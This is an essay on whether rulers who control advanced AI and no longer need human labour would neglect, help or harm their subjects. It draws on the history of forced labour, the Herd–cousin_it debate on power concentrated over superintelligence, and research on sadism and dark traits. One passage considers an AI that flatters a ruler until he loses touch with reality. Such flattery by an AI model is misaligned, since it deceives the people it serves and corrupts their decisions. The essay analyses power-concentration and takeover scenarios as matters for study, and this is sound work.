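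Schooling takes years to pay off. If a dollar spent on it eventually returns $1.20, a ruler with a 60% chance of still being in power by then can expect only 0.6 × $1.20 = 72 cents, so he won't spend the dollar. If AI made his position safe, he could count on the full $1.20 and would start building schools. A ruler who fears nobody may therefore treat people better than a nervous one would, but only while they remain productive.

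Families and firms face a similar choice. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) notes that people have less reason to pay for their own education if employers will pay less for human intelligence. Firms may also prefer to train machines, since a well-trained employee can ask for a raise. Myerson suggests taxing AI to subsidise human education. This seems a good idea for a government that already wants educated citizens, but it would not give other rulers a reason to want their subjects educated.

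Rulers have also had motives for schooling that Olson's argument leaves out. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, in *Raised to Obey* (2024), found that many governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schools after civil wars, hoping to produce obedient citizens. Because this motive is based on fear, it wouldn't help people whom the ruler doesn't fear.

Pensioners are a bigger problem for the theory. A new hip for a 90-year-old adds nothing to output, yet rich democracies pay for many of them. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, calls the retired baby boomers the most powerful group in every Western country. He thinks this arrangement works because the people with the jobs and the guns don't want chaos. Pensioners also vote, and most younger people have parents and expect to grow old. So rulers can need people for something other than their work.

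### How many supporters a ruler needs

Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues built a theory around this view in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their theory, a ruler needs the support of a "winning coalition" to stay in power. In a dictatorship it might be a few hundred generals and officials, and in a democracy it is roughly half the voters. The ruler can reward its members with private goods, such as money and jobs, or with public goods, such as clean water, which everyone enjoys whether or not they support him.

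Suppose a ruler has $1 billion, enough to build a new water system worth $100 to each person in the country. If he depends on 1,000 people, he can give them $1 million each, and they will prefer the money. If he depends on 20 million people, the same money comes to only $50 each, so they would rather have the water system. The rest of the population then gets clean water too, because the ruler has too many supporters to win over with cash.

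Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that countries with larger coalitions provide more public goods. But when Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone redid the analysis with better controls for democracy in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), most of the effects of coalition size disappeared. Large coalitions and democracy usually occur together, so it is hard to tell whether public goods depend on the number of supporters or on something else about democracies, such as a free press.

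AI could make the coalition very small. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) describes how every dictator has needed police, censors and bureaucrats whom he can't trust. Able subordinates are the most dangerous, so dictators tend to appoint loyal fools and govern badly. AI could watch these people more closely, or do their jobs. The title suggests that Gunitsky doesn't expect this to go smoothly, but a ruler would have fewer people to please with each official he replaced.

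If the coalition shrinks to 1,000 people, the theory predicts that everyone else gets very little. If it shrinks to nobody, the ruler no longer has to give $1 million to each of 1,000 cronies, so he has $1 billion to spend as he likes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accept that rulers differ in what they do with money left over after paying their supporters: some steal it, and some spend it on projects they believe will help the country. If a ruler needed no supporters, all the money would be left over, and how he used it would depend on his character. This makes abandonment less certain than the intelligence curse implies.

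### When being needed brings cruelty

Bueno de Mesquita has used Leopold II to show that institutions matter more than character. In Belgium, where Leopold needed a parliament and a growing number of voters, his governments passed laws that limited child labour. In the Congo he answered to almost nobody, and his agents took hostages, including children. But although Leopold did not need the support of the Congolese, their labour was extremely useful to him, and his need for it did them terrible harm.

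*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* asks how well institutions served people before AI, and the history of forced labour makes this a serious question. Peasants grew all the food in medieval Europe but had hardly any say in how it was governed. Borretti explains this with a rough formula, in which a group has power if it can coordinate and can also either fight or withhold necessary work. Peasants were poor, scattered and illiterate, so they rarely managed to act together. He expects that people after AI will be able to talk to one another easily but will have no necessary work to withhold.

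In the Congo, cruelty followed the value of the work quite closely. Air-filled tyres came on the market in the late 1880s, and world demand for rubber rose suddenly. Wild rubber vines filled the forests of the Congo basin, but people had to go in on foot to tap them. Leopold granted huge territories to companies such as ABIR, which had the right to force villagers to collect rubber. In the late 1890s, a kilo cost ABIR about 1.35 francs to gather and ship, and sold in Antwerp for up to 10 francs. As the nearest vines died, the villagers had to go further to meet the same quota.

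The harm from living where a company could put people to work seems to have lasted for over a century. The economists Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero, in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021), compared places just inside the old borders of the rubber concessions with places just outside. People inside are still poorer, less educated and less healthy. The concessions' owners had drawn these borders largely along rivers, before anyone knew much about the land, so the two sides were probably similar to begin with.

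### Why employers use force

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) models when employers coerce workers. In the model, a worker accepts an employer's offer only if it is at least as good as refusing. The employer can improve the offer by paying more, or make refusal worse by hiring guards.

In a simplified example, a worker can live on his own plot about as well as he would on $5 a day, but he would produce $10 worth of sugar a day on an employer's estate. If the employer pays him $5, the employer keeps $5. Guards who cost $2 a day could make refusing so dangerous that the worker accepts $1, and the employer then keeps $7. Force is more profitable, so the employer uses it. But if the worker could produce only $2 worth of sugar, guards and food would cost more than he brought in, so the employer would leave him alone.

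In the full model, the worker chooses how hard to work, and the employer pays him only when the work succeeds. Force reduces the pay needed for each success, so it saves the most money on people who succeed often. This is why Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that employers use more force when the product is worth more. They also find that employers use less force on workers who could live well elsewhere. Such workers are expensive to motivate, so the employer demands less effort from them and has less to gain from force.

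The model helps explain an old puzzle about the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's people after 1347. Labour became scarce everywhere, yet serfdom slowly died out in England, where peasants could slip away to another lord or a town short of workers. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later bound their peasants more tightly. Scarcity made labour more valuable, which encouraged force, but it also gave workers better places to run to, which discouraged it. Either effect could be stronger, depending on whether workers really had somewhere to go.

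There is good evidence from nineteenth-century Britain that people are more likely to be coerced when those with power over them need them more. Employers could prosecute workers who left before their contracts ended, and Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman, in *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013), found that prosecutions rose when demand for an area's products increased.

AI would make forced labour less profitable by lowering the value of most people's work, but it would also make it more profitable by leaving them with fewer other ways to earn a living. People whose work is worth almost nothing should be safe from forced labour. The danger is to people who do the last jobs that machines can't, such as repairs in awkward places, after every other employer has stopped hiring.

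### What unneeded people lose and what they escape

People whose work is no longer needed are no longer forced to do it with quotas and whips, and they may also become free to leave. About three million people left East Germany before 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall, largely because it was losing doctors, engineers and young workers. A government that had replaced its doctors with machines would have no reason to shoot them at the border. But the doctors would need somewhere to go, and other countries with the same machines might not want them either.

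When people are no longer needed, nobody else has a selfish reason to feed them. Roman slave owners used to leave sick slaves on an island in the Tiber to avoid the trouble of treating them. The emperor Claudius ruled that slaves abandoned there would be free if they recovered, and that an owner who killed a sick slave instead would be guilty of murder. In 1752 Maryland passed a law to stop owners from freeing slaves who were disabled or too old to work. Freedom normally benefits a slave, but these owners were using it to get rid of people who had become an expense.

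Whether people are better off when rulers stop needing them depends mostly on what they have to live on afterwards. A villager in the Congo whose rubber nobody wanted could go back to his fields, and would surely have been glad to. An office worker today is closer to Bengal's landless labourers, and no longer being useful could be a disaster for her even though nobody is hurting her.

### Whether forced workers were at least kept alive

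Defenders of the pessimistic view can reply that even a slave owner had to keep his slaves alive, while a ruler who needs nobody doesn't have to keep anyone alive. The history of American slavery gives this some support. Fewer than 400,000 Africans landed in what became the United States as slaves, but by 1860 about four million enslaved people lived there. Slaves were expensive, especially after Congress banned their import from 1808, and owners profited from their children.

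In Jamaica, by contrast, about a million Africans landed, but only some 311,000 enslaved people were living on the island when Britain abolished slavery in 1834. Traders shipped some of the arrivals on to other colonies, and tropical disease killed many. But sugar planters also worked people extremely hard, and for most of the eighteenth century many planters thought it cheaper to buy new slaves than to keep those they had healthy or raise children. After Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, planters had more reason to look after the people they already held.

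This suggests that owners cared about a worker's life only to the extent that a replacement was expensive. Suppose better food and rest cost $50 a year per worker and cut the yearly risk of death from 20% to 5%. An owner who would have to pay $1,000 for another slave saves an average of 0.15 × $1,000 = $150 a year per worker, so the food and rest are worth paying for. An owner who can get another worker for $20 saves only $3, so they are not.

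The American South came close to this experiment after the Civil War, when states rented out prisoners, most of them black, to plantations, mines and railway builders. The employers needed the labour as much as slave owners had, but they hadn't bought the men. In 1883 a southerner told a conference on charities, "One dies, get another." In 1882, about one in six of Mississippi's black state convicts died.

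Some rulers have hated a group so much that they killed workers they badly needed and could not easily replace. By 1942 Germany was desperately short of labour, and the SS rented prisoners to the chemical company IG Farben for its factory at Auschwitz. Many of the Jewish prisoners there survived only three or four months. The SS sent those who became too weak to work to the gas chambers. It had already murdered most of the other Jews brought to Auschwitz when they arrived, including many who could have worked.

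The need for labour has protected people whom someone had to pay for or could not replace, unless someone wanted them dead for another reason. AI could remove this protection before it removes the work. If a robot costs $1 an hour to run, people might keep some jobs by accepting less than that, but their employer would have no reason to spend money on keeping them healthy when a robot could replace them.

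## The view that abundance makes decent treatment cheap

Cheap robots would remove an employer's reason to keep workers healthy, but they would also make food, housing and medicine much cheaper to provide. A ruler who owned enough robots could keep everyone comfortable and hardly notice the expense. Even if he weren't a good man, a slight preference for other people doing well would be enough for him to do it.

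Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety on LessWrong, makes the strongest case for this view in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026). ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Herd imagines one person, or a few, controlling an obedient ASI that has no rivals. He would prefer that nobody built ASI yet, but he thinks this arrangement would be safer than giving everybody an AI that could invent new weapons. He also thinks such a ruler would probably treat people well.

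The essay grew out of a debate with another LessWrong user, cousin_it, who thinks such rulers would mistreat everyone else. The two exchanged drafts privately for about a month, each revising in response to the other's points, and still disagreed when they published in 2026.

### Greed, ignorance and competition

Herd thinks masters and rulers have mostly hurt people because they wanted something from them. His main example is Russian serfdom. A noble who freed his serfs would have ruined himself, and even smaller kindnesses, such as demanding less unpaid work, would have cost him money. Nobles also competed for status, partly through wealth. Some of the worst treatment seems to have come from nobles close to bankruptcy, who took more from their serfs to save their own families. Herd concludes that the nobles gave other people's happiness very little weight, but not negative weight. He admits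 that everything he knows about the period comes from asking AI models, so the example is better as an illustration than as evidence.

The idea fits into a simple condition. Suppose a ruler counts one rouble's worth of good to somebody else as w roubles of his own. He helps when

w × B > c

where B is the benefit to the other person and c is what the help costs him. Take a noble whose w is 0.02. If he lets a family off 10 roubles of dues, he counts their gain as 20 kopecks and his own loss as 10 roubles, so he collects the dues. If machines could give the family the same benefit for 10 kopecks, he would tell them to do it. His character is the same in both cases.

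A commenter on Herd's essay objected that most people could steal a purse from someone weaker almost any day, and that they are decent because they don't. He said people who torture for profit are evil even if they would stop once it was no longer profitable. Herd replied that he was talking about a world in which profit no longer matters, because the ruler's AI can outproduce everyone.

This answers the point about profit but not the one about pleasure. Herd says that sexual exploitation of serfs was probably not rare, and that the motive was mainly sexual, not sadistic. Machines can make bread almost free, but they don't reduce the pleasure a man forgoes when he gives up a particular woman who doesn't want him. That pleasure is c in this case, so abundance leaves c unchanged. Herd suggests that a ruler who wasn't very sadistic would rather have partners who liked him, but many nobles presumably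 had the same preference and still exploited serfs.

Herd also blames ignorance. A Soviet party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev that his region would triple its meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Mao Zedong's government had people kill sparrows because they ate grain, and the insects the sparrows would have eaten then attacked the crops. Herd reckons that famines caused by bad management have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has, though he notes that the figure depends on how you count deaths that rulers didn't want but were willing to accept. An honest and extremely capable adviser could prevent mistakes like these.

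Some rulers have got rid of honest advisers. In July 1959 the Chinese defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a letter criticising the Great Leap Forward, the crash programme that was by then causing famine. Mao dismissed him, and the worst year of the famine followed. Better information would have saved those people only if Mao had been willing to listen.

### What a decent income would cost

One possible line for a decent income is $30 a day. According to Brewminate's *Economic growth inequality and reducing global poverty*, about 85% of the world's people live on less than that, compared with 14% of Danes. There are now about 8.3 billion people, so giving each of them $30 a day would cost

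$30 × 365 × 8.3 billion ≈ $91 trillion a year

The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2026 at $223 trillion, adjusted for local prices. This is the right figure to compare with the $30 line, which is also adjusted because a dollar buys much more in India than in Switzerland. At market exchange rates, world output is about $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the IMF's latest forecasts. The table shows what share of the adjusted output the ruler would need, now and after growth, if the population stayed the same. The last column is for a more comfortable $100 a day.

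| World output | $30 a day for everyone | $100 a day for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 41% | 136% |
| Ten times today's | 4.1% | 14% |
| A hundred times today's | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Prices have risen since researchers first used the $30 line, and at $40 a day the shares in the middle column would be a third higher. Most people today also earn at least part of their living, so a government would only have to top up their income, but a ruler with no use for workers would have to pay all of it.

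If output grows enough, a ruler's subjects could do well even if he never becomes more generous. Suppose he always gives away 1% of output. Each person would get about 74 cents a day now, which is not enough to live on. At ten times today's output, each would get about $7.40, and at a hundred times, about $74, more than double the $30 line. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point as a joke in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander tells readers who fear ending up poor that their worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

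However, the wealth has to come before rulers stop needing their subjects. The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% this year, and at that rate it would take about 75 years to become ten times larger. At 30% a year, which would need an extraordinary acceleration from AI, it would take about nine. A ruler who stopped needing people before most of this growth had happened would have to give up something like 41% of output to keep them all at a decent standard, and slight goodwill would not be enough for that.

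Land, for example, would also stay scarce in a rich world, even if output grew a hundredfold. Farming takes up close to half of the Earth's habitable land, and if the ruler wanted that land for something else, he would be giving up a lot by leaving it to people, however rich he was. He could avoid this by making food in factories or getting his own resources from space, but again only after he had the technology.

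Cousin_it objects that there may be several competing rulers, in which case generosity could be a handicap, as Drago and Laine argued about countries. The size of the handicap depends on how much a ruler gives away. If two economies would each grow by 30% a year with everything reinvested, and growth falls in proportion to what the ruler gives away, then giving away 1% lowers growth to 29.7%. After fifty years, that ruler's economy would be about 11% smaller than his rival's, which might lose him a close war but wouldn't make his position hopeless. Giving away 41% would put him far behind within a few years. Herd thinks the intense competition would be brief, and that even 1% of such wealth would make people richer than they have ever been. Cousin_it thinks competition can use up any amount of wealth, so abundance might never arrive.

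### Why cheapness is not enough

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputes the claim that AI will leave us alone because the solar system has plenty of room. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy if it left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury goods magnate, had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune is $77. Arnault is not going to send you $77. He could easily do it "if he wanted to", but being rich doesn't make him want to.

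In terms of the earlier condition, Yudkowsky is describing a mind whose w is zero. The product w × B is then zero however large the benefit to others, so the mind would give up nothing to help them. He also doubts that people could buy the sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but this doesn't show that the stronger country gains more by trading than by taking the other's land. Yudkowsky's example is the European settlement of America.

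He was writing about AI that doesn't care about people at all, and he allows for an exception if a mind has some fondness for something that lives on Earth. A human ruler very probably would have some, because he grew up among people and most likely has friends, relatives and a town he remembers. Herd points out that the average person gives little to strangers but rarely gives nothing.

Experiments suggest that giving nothing is more common than that. In the "dictator game", a player receives money and decides how much to give a stranger, who has no say in the decision. Christoph Engel, in *Dictator Games* (2011), pooled the results of hundreds of versions of the game. Players gave away 28% on average, but 36% gave nothing. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List also let players take money from the stranger, as a ruler can, and far fewer then gave any. These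 results are only a rough guide to how many rulers would have a w of zero, because most of the players were students deciding about a few dollars, and someone who keeps $10 may still not want millions of people to starve.

Ending most extreme poverty is a real example of a gift that the world could afford and hasn't made. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses household surveys from 23 countries, where half of the world's poorest people live, to estimate that cutting extreme poverty there from 12% to 1% would cost $170 billion a year. That figure allows for the difficulty of finding out who is poor, and is still less than a fifth of the cost of a universal basic income. Doing the same worldwide would cost about 0.3% of world output, or $318 billion a year according to Stanford GSB.

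Cousin_it makes a similar argument about homelessness. If people were good enough by nature, he says, there wouldn't be so much easily preventable homelessness, and our record limits how good we can expect a ruler to be. This is a fair challenge, but extreme poverty persists partly because nobody is in charge of ending it. Each government can hope that others will pay, and has voters who want the money spent at home. A ruler of the whole world could end it with one instruction to his AI, and couldn't leave it to anyone else. So the record probably makes people look somewhat worse than they would be in his place.

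A ruler with goodwill might still care only about his own nation, or people of his own faith, and barely think about the rest. Abundance would also make it easy to replace people as well as look after them, and Cousin_it adds that a ruler might not even prefer humans as we are. With enough technology, he could create new creatures that pleased him more, or keep some people and discard the others.

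### Whether secure power improves people

Herd relies partly on the goodwill that a ruler starts with, but he also thinks that "secure power probably purifies". In his view, people who say that power corrupts are confusing power with the struggle for it. He thinks circumstances strongly affect how people behave and, over time, their character. Every ruler so far has had rivals, flatterers and a limited lifespan. A ruler with an obedient ASI would be safe, could get the truth by asking for it, and might have centuries to think.

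Herd expects that during those centuries the ruler would hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and would ask his AI whether they had a point. Most people would also rather be heroes than villains if both are equally easy. Herd guesses that after enough reflection most rulers would want others to be free and happy, while keeping a great deal for their own projects. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%.

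Herd uses "purify" to mean that a person's values become more consistent, so someone who was cruel on balance would become worse. He therefore puts the risk of a very bad outcome at 1–10% for the people most likely to gain control, though he says he is very uncertain. His ranges add up to 100%, which leaves almost no room for a ruler who simply neglects people. Herd is mainly interested in the long-run outcome and accepts that the transition could be rough. His estimate might still count it as a good outcome if a ruler let a generation starve, then regretted it and built a paradise for the survivors.

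Cousin_it doubts that the ruler would want an honest AI. He says rulers have always liked yes-men, and mentions that the US government had recently demanded AI from Anthropic that wouldn't restrict it. A flattering AI could let the ruler gradually lose touch with reality, until other people seemed less important or less real to him. Herd replies that a very capable AI wouldn't flatter anyone by accident. The ruler would have to order it to, and he would remember giving the order, which Herd thinks is harder to live with than ordinary self-deception. But Mao presumably remembered dismissing Peng, so the memory of such an order may not be enough to stop a ruler from deceiving himself.

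A commenter on the debate argued that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve because something has gone wrong, and many try entertainment and shopping first. A ruler with endless amusements might never move on from them. The commenter compared him to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces difficulty only when he requests it. We wouldn't expect such a child to become as good a person as he could be.

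The same commenter thought that Herd was in effect assuming a small chance, every day, that the ruler asks his AI how to make life better for everyone. Given enough time, he is almost certain to ask. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 each day, the probability that he asks is 84% within fifty years and 97% within a hundred. But the average wait is 27 years, and people who have lost their wages and have no land can't wait that long. The ruler might also first make a different request that changes him so that he never asks. If that different request is three times as likely as the question on any given day, the chance that he ever asks falls to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

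Herd answered that the ruler doesn't need to improve, as long as he already wishes people slightly more good than ill. This retreat is sensible, but it gives up the most original part of Herd's essay and returns to the question of how many people have enough goodwill that they would act on it.

Rulers who inherited safe thrones are probably the best available test of whether security improves people, but they are a weak one. Manuel Eisner's *Killing Kings* (2011) found that about 15% of 1,513 European monarchs from 600 to 1800 were murdered. This supports Herd's point that rulers have seldom been secure.

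Louis XIV of France lived through a serious rebellion as a boy, but by the 1680s nobody in the country could threaten him. French Protestants had lost their fortresses in 1629 and had mostly stayed loyal during the rebellion. Louis nevertheless had soldiers move into their homes until they converted, and in 1685 he banned their religion. Perhaps 200,000 of them fled, including many skilled craftsmen whom France could have used. Louis seems to have thought he was saving souls. Cousin_it worries about this sort of ruler, who means well and forces his beliefs on everyone.

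Peter Leopold, who inherited Tuscany in 1765 at 18, supports Herd's view better. He abolished torture and the death penalty in 1786, and spent years working on a constitution that would have limited his own power. But there are many kings of both kinds, so the conclusion would depend on which examples one chose.

The larger studies measure economic growth, which is a poor measure of kindness. Timothy Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol, in *The Logic of Hereditary Rule* (2017), found that between 1874 and 2004 economies grew faster under hereditary leaders, but only in countries that put few limits on their leaders. They think this is because family rule improves leaders' incentives, not their character. *The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2015) found that economies tended to do worse the longer a dictator stayed in office. This counts a little against Herd, although a dictator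 who has lasted thirty years may still be afraid, and his age could also explain the result. Nobody seems to have measured whether monarchs became kinder as their thrones became safer. Herd could fairly reply that none of them had an honest superintelligence to talk to, but then his claim rests on general psychology, which he himself calls indirect support.

### Gifts and rights

Even if Herd is right about most rulers, their subjects would depend on the rulers' continued generosity. Herd thinks a secure ruler is unlikely to commit himself to any future course, because that would mean giving up his freedom. Herd regards this as mostly good, since it leaves the ruler able to improve, but the ruler could also stop feeding people.

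Greed would give the ruler little reason to stop paying his subjects an income. At a hundred times today's output, he would save only 0.41% by cutting everyone off. But he would also lose nothing, since his subjects would be neither useful nor threatening to him. A quarrel or a new religion might therefore be enough to make him end their income. Even Kuwait, which has been very generous to its citizens, has recently taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of them.

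Foreign aid shows how quickly a government can withdraw help, even when that help costs it little. In early 2025 the US government froze most of its foreign aid and began closing the agency that ran it, though the agency had cost less than 1% of federal spending. Hundreds of soup kitchens in Sudan shut within weeks. The people who ate there couldn't vote in US elections or take anyone to court.

A right to a benefit gives people some way to make the giver keep providing it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York City couldn't stop a person's welfare payments without holding a hearing first. Officials complied because they were part of a legal system that they didn't control. If a ruler's police were machines that obeyed only him, a court could issue the same ruling against him but would have nobody to enforce it. Peter Leopold never brought his constitution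 into force, and the death penalty he had abolished was back within five years of his leaving Tuscany in 1790.

Living on gifts can also change how people behave. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master can interfere whenever he likes and the slave has to keep him in a good mood. This is a much smaller complaint than hunger, but it is a problem for Herd, who expects the ruler to grow wiser by listening to critics, because people whose food depends on the ruler's mood will be careful about criticising him.

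Shares in the machines would give people an income of their own, but under this ruler it would be no safer than charity. A share is a claim that courts and police have to enforce, so it would be worth whatever he chose to pay. Some writers expect that today's shares in AI companies will one day buy whole galaxies, but *On owning galaxies* calls this a failure of imagination and doubts that property rights would survive such a change. Machines that refused any order to cut off people's food would protect them better. But somebody would have to build them that way before the ruler took control, and a ruler who couldn't overrule them would no longer have the absolute power that Herd has in mind.

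## The view that some rulers want others to suffer

Darya Saltykova, a rich widow in eighteenth-century Moscow, owned about 600 serfs. She beat her servants with sticks and logs for faults such as a badly washed floor, and ordered her grooms to flog them, sometimes to death. Most of the victims were women and girls. Investigators suspected her of killing 138 people, and in 1768 the authorities found her guilty of 38 deaths. Every serf she killed was worth money to her, and none had threatened her.

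Saltykova looks like an exception to Herd's view that Russian nobles cared little about their serfs but bore them no ill will. If w, the weight a ruler gives to other people's good, is below zero, he hurts someone when

−w × H > c

where H is the harm to the victim and c is what it costs him to inflict it. Suppose his w is −0.02. He counts 10 roubles' worth of harm to a servant as a gain of 20 kopecks, so he won't bother if the harm costs him a rouble. If machines can do it for 10 kopecks, he will. Abundance makes kindness cheap for a ruler who wishes people slightly well, but it makes cruelty just as cheap for one who wishes them slightly ill. Safety wouldn't stop him either, since it would only remove his fear of revenge.

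### Pleasure, punishment and rank

Some people enjoy hurting or dominating others. Experiments suggest that sadists care whether the other person is really suffering, so a sadistic ruler would probably want living, conscious victims rather than robots that only imitate pain. Domination also seems to require real people, because a ruler would get little satisfaction from controlling something that has no will of its own. But many people enjoy violent video games, and some cruel rulers might be content with a very good imitation.

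Other people want to punish. They may believe that heretics or traitors deserve to suffer, or they may simply hate them. A substitute won't do, because the punishment has to fall on the people they blame. A ruler who wants those people to feel pain has to keep them alive. But people who hate are often satisfied with less. In 1661 English royalists dug up the body of Oliver Cromwell, who had helped to execute their king, and hanged and beheaded it. A ruler who hates a whole people might likewise be satisfied once they were all dead. That would be monstrous, but it would not require keeping anyone alive to suffer.

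A ruler might also want other people to rank below them. In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at Harvard's school of public health whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income, even though prices were the same in both cases. David Althaus, who studies the dangers of cruel and fanatical leaders, thinks contests for status could become more common as scarcity declines.

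This ruler needs conscious people who know that they rank below him, but those people don't have to suffer. Nobles at Versailles competed for the honour of holding a candle while Louis XIV undressed, and they lived very well. A ruler with enormous wealth could keep everyone comfortable and still be far above them, but he might prefer to widen the gap by making them worse off.

### Malevolent traits

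Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that some people have lasting dispositions that make them likely to harm others, and that these people often gain power. Their examples include Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein and Kim Il-sung. A technology as powerful as advanced AI could let one such person do much more damage than any of these men did, and for much longer. Althaus and Baumann therefore recommended research into ways to keep malevolent people out of power, including tests of character that a clever person couldn't fake.

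Althaus and Baumann relied mainly on four traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad. Sadism is the enjoyment of other people's suffering. Psychopathy involves a lack of emotional empathy and guilt, often with recklessness. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends, and narcissism combines self-importance with a sense of entitlement.

These traits would lead to very different treatment of people who were neither useful nor threatening. A Machiavellian ruler would have no reason to manipulate them. A merely callous ruler would probably neglect them, and a narcissist might keep them well fed so that they would cheer him. Of these rulers, only the sadist would have a reason to hurt them when there was nothing to gain. Spite, a willingness to accept a loss in order to harm someone, would have the same effect.

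However, the traits tend to occur together. The psychologist Morten Moshagen and his colleagues think the traits all partly express one tendency (the "dark factor") to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly and find beliefs that justify doing so. If so, a ruler who was ruthless in gaining power is more likely than most people to enjoy cruelty.

It is hard to say how many people have these traits to a worrying degree, because the traits vary continuously and any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. In one analysis of 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults, the estimated rate of psychopathy in the general population was 4.5%, but it was 1.2% when measured with a checklist that gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour. Estimates of narcissistic personality disorder vary even more. In a survey of 43,093 Americans, the rate was 6.2% if at least one symptom had to cause problems in a person's life, and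 1.0% if every symptom counted towards the diagnosis had to cause problems. Both rules might exclude narcissists who are happy with themselves, though such people could be more likely to succeed in politics than miserable narcissists.

### What people admit to in questionnaires

More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries have answered a 16-item questionnaire on the dark factor. Althaus and two co-authors later highlighted one item, which says that the respondent "would like to make some people suffer", even if it meant going to hell with them. About 16.7% agreed, including 6.4% who strongly agreed. More than a fifth said they would take a punch if someone they disliked got two, and about 12% denied that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable.

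The 17% figure is alarming, but it can include vengeful people as well as sadists, because the statement is about *some* people. A woman thinking of the man who murdered her sister could agree with it and never wish harm on anyone else. She would have a negative w for one person and a positive w for nearly everybody else, and her neighbours would have little to fear if she became a dictator. The answers don't show whether vengeance or sadism is more common among those who agreed.

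The mention of hell also makes the answers hard to interpret, because a believer who agrees is accepting endless pain while an atheist is accepting nothing. Some respondents probably clicked carelessly or enjoyed giving a shocking answer. Agreeing with a survey question has no consequences for the respondent, and most people who fantasise about revenge never take it.

Still, people have more reason to hide such wishes than to invent them, especially if they want a powerful job. The answers make it hard to believe that ill will is extremely rare. They are much weaker evidence of how many people would act on it if they could do so safely, and questionnaires are probably the wrong way to find that out.

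### Killing bugs and blasting strangers

In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013), Buckels, Jones and Paulhus tried to observe cruelty in the laboratory. They told 71 psychology students that the study was about tolerance for difficult jobs, and let them choose between killing bugs, helping to kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring pain from ice water. Those who chose to kill received three live pill bugs, named Muffin, Ike and Tootsie, and a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound. A hidden barrier kept the bugs safe from the blades.

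Nineteen students chose to kill bugs, and another nineteen chose to help kill them. Those who chose to kill had the highest average score on a questionnaire about enjoying hurting others. Among students with high scores, those who ground up bugs also reported more pleasure afterwards than those who picked another task. But the link between sadism and the choice of task was statistically significant only after Buckels and colleagues adjusted for gender and fear of bugs. None of the options was pleasant, so students who chose to kill bugs didn't necessarily enjoy killing.

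In their second experiment, another 71 students played a game against a fictitious opponent. Whoever pressed a button faster could blast the other with white noise for up to five seconds, at up to 90 decibels. The opponent never blasted the students. Some of the students could blast him as soon as they won a round, while the others first had to count how often a particular letter appeared in several paragraphs of nonsense.

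When giving blasts took no work, students who scored higher on sadism gave stronger blasts (a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match), but so did those who scored higher on psychopathy (0.62). When it required tedious work, sadism was still linked to more punishment (0.40), but the link with psychopathy was weak (0.22). Buckels and colleagues concluded that only sadists would make an effort to hurt an innocent person. The evidence for this is weak, though, because only 39 students were in the group that had to work. When the researchers accounted for all the traits together, the result for sadism was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08).

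A ruler with obedient machines would be more like the students who didn't have to count letters, because he could hurt people with no effort. Even a ruler who wouldn't go out of his way to be cruel might hurt people casually. The worry therefore applies to people with little empathy as well as to sadists, though a burst of noise in a game is much milder than torture.

It is unclear whether anyone has repeated these two experiments exactly. *On the relation of boredom and sadistic aggression* is the closest later work, and reports nine studies linking boredom with sadism. In one, participants watched either a boring film or a more interesting one in a cubicle with three named maggots and a coffee grinder. Most left the maggots alone, but 12 of the 13 people who ground any were watching the boring film, according to the British Psychological Society. When people had several other things to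 do, boredom led to cruelty only among those already inclined to sadism. A bored ruler with endless entertainment might therefore harm others only if he was already inclined to cruelty.

There is also some doubt about what the sadism questionnaires measure. FORRT's *The next distinction without a difference*, an entry in a database of replications, describes research that found the scales for sadism and everyday psychopathy largely measure the same thing. A later study confirmed this. If questionnaires can't tell the two traits apart, a test of character could not reliably distinguish a ruler who would neglect his subjects from one who would torment them.

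### Power without respect

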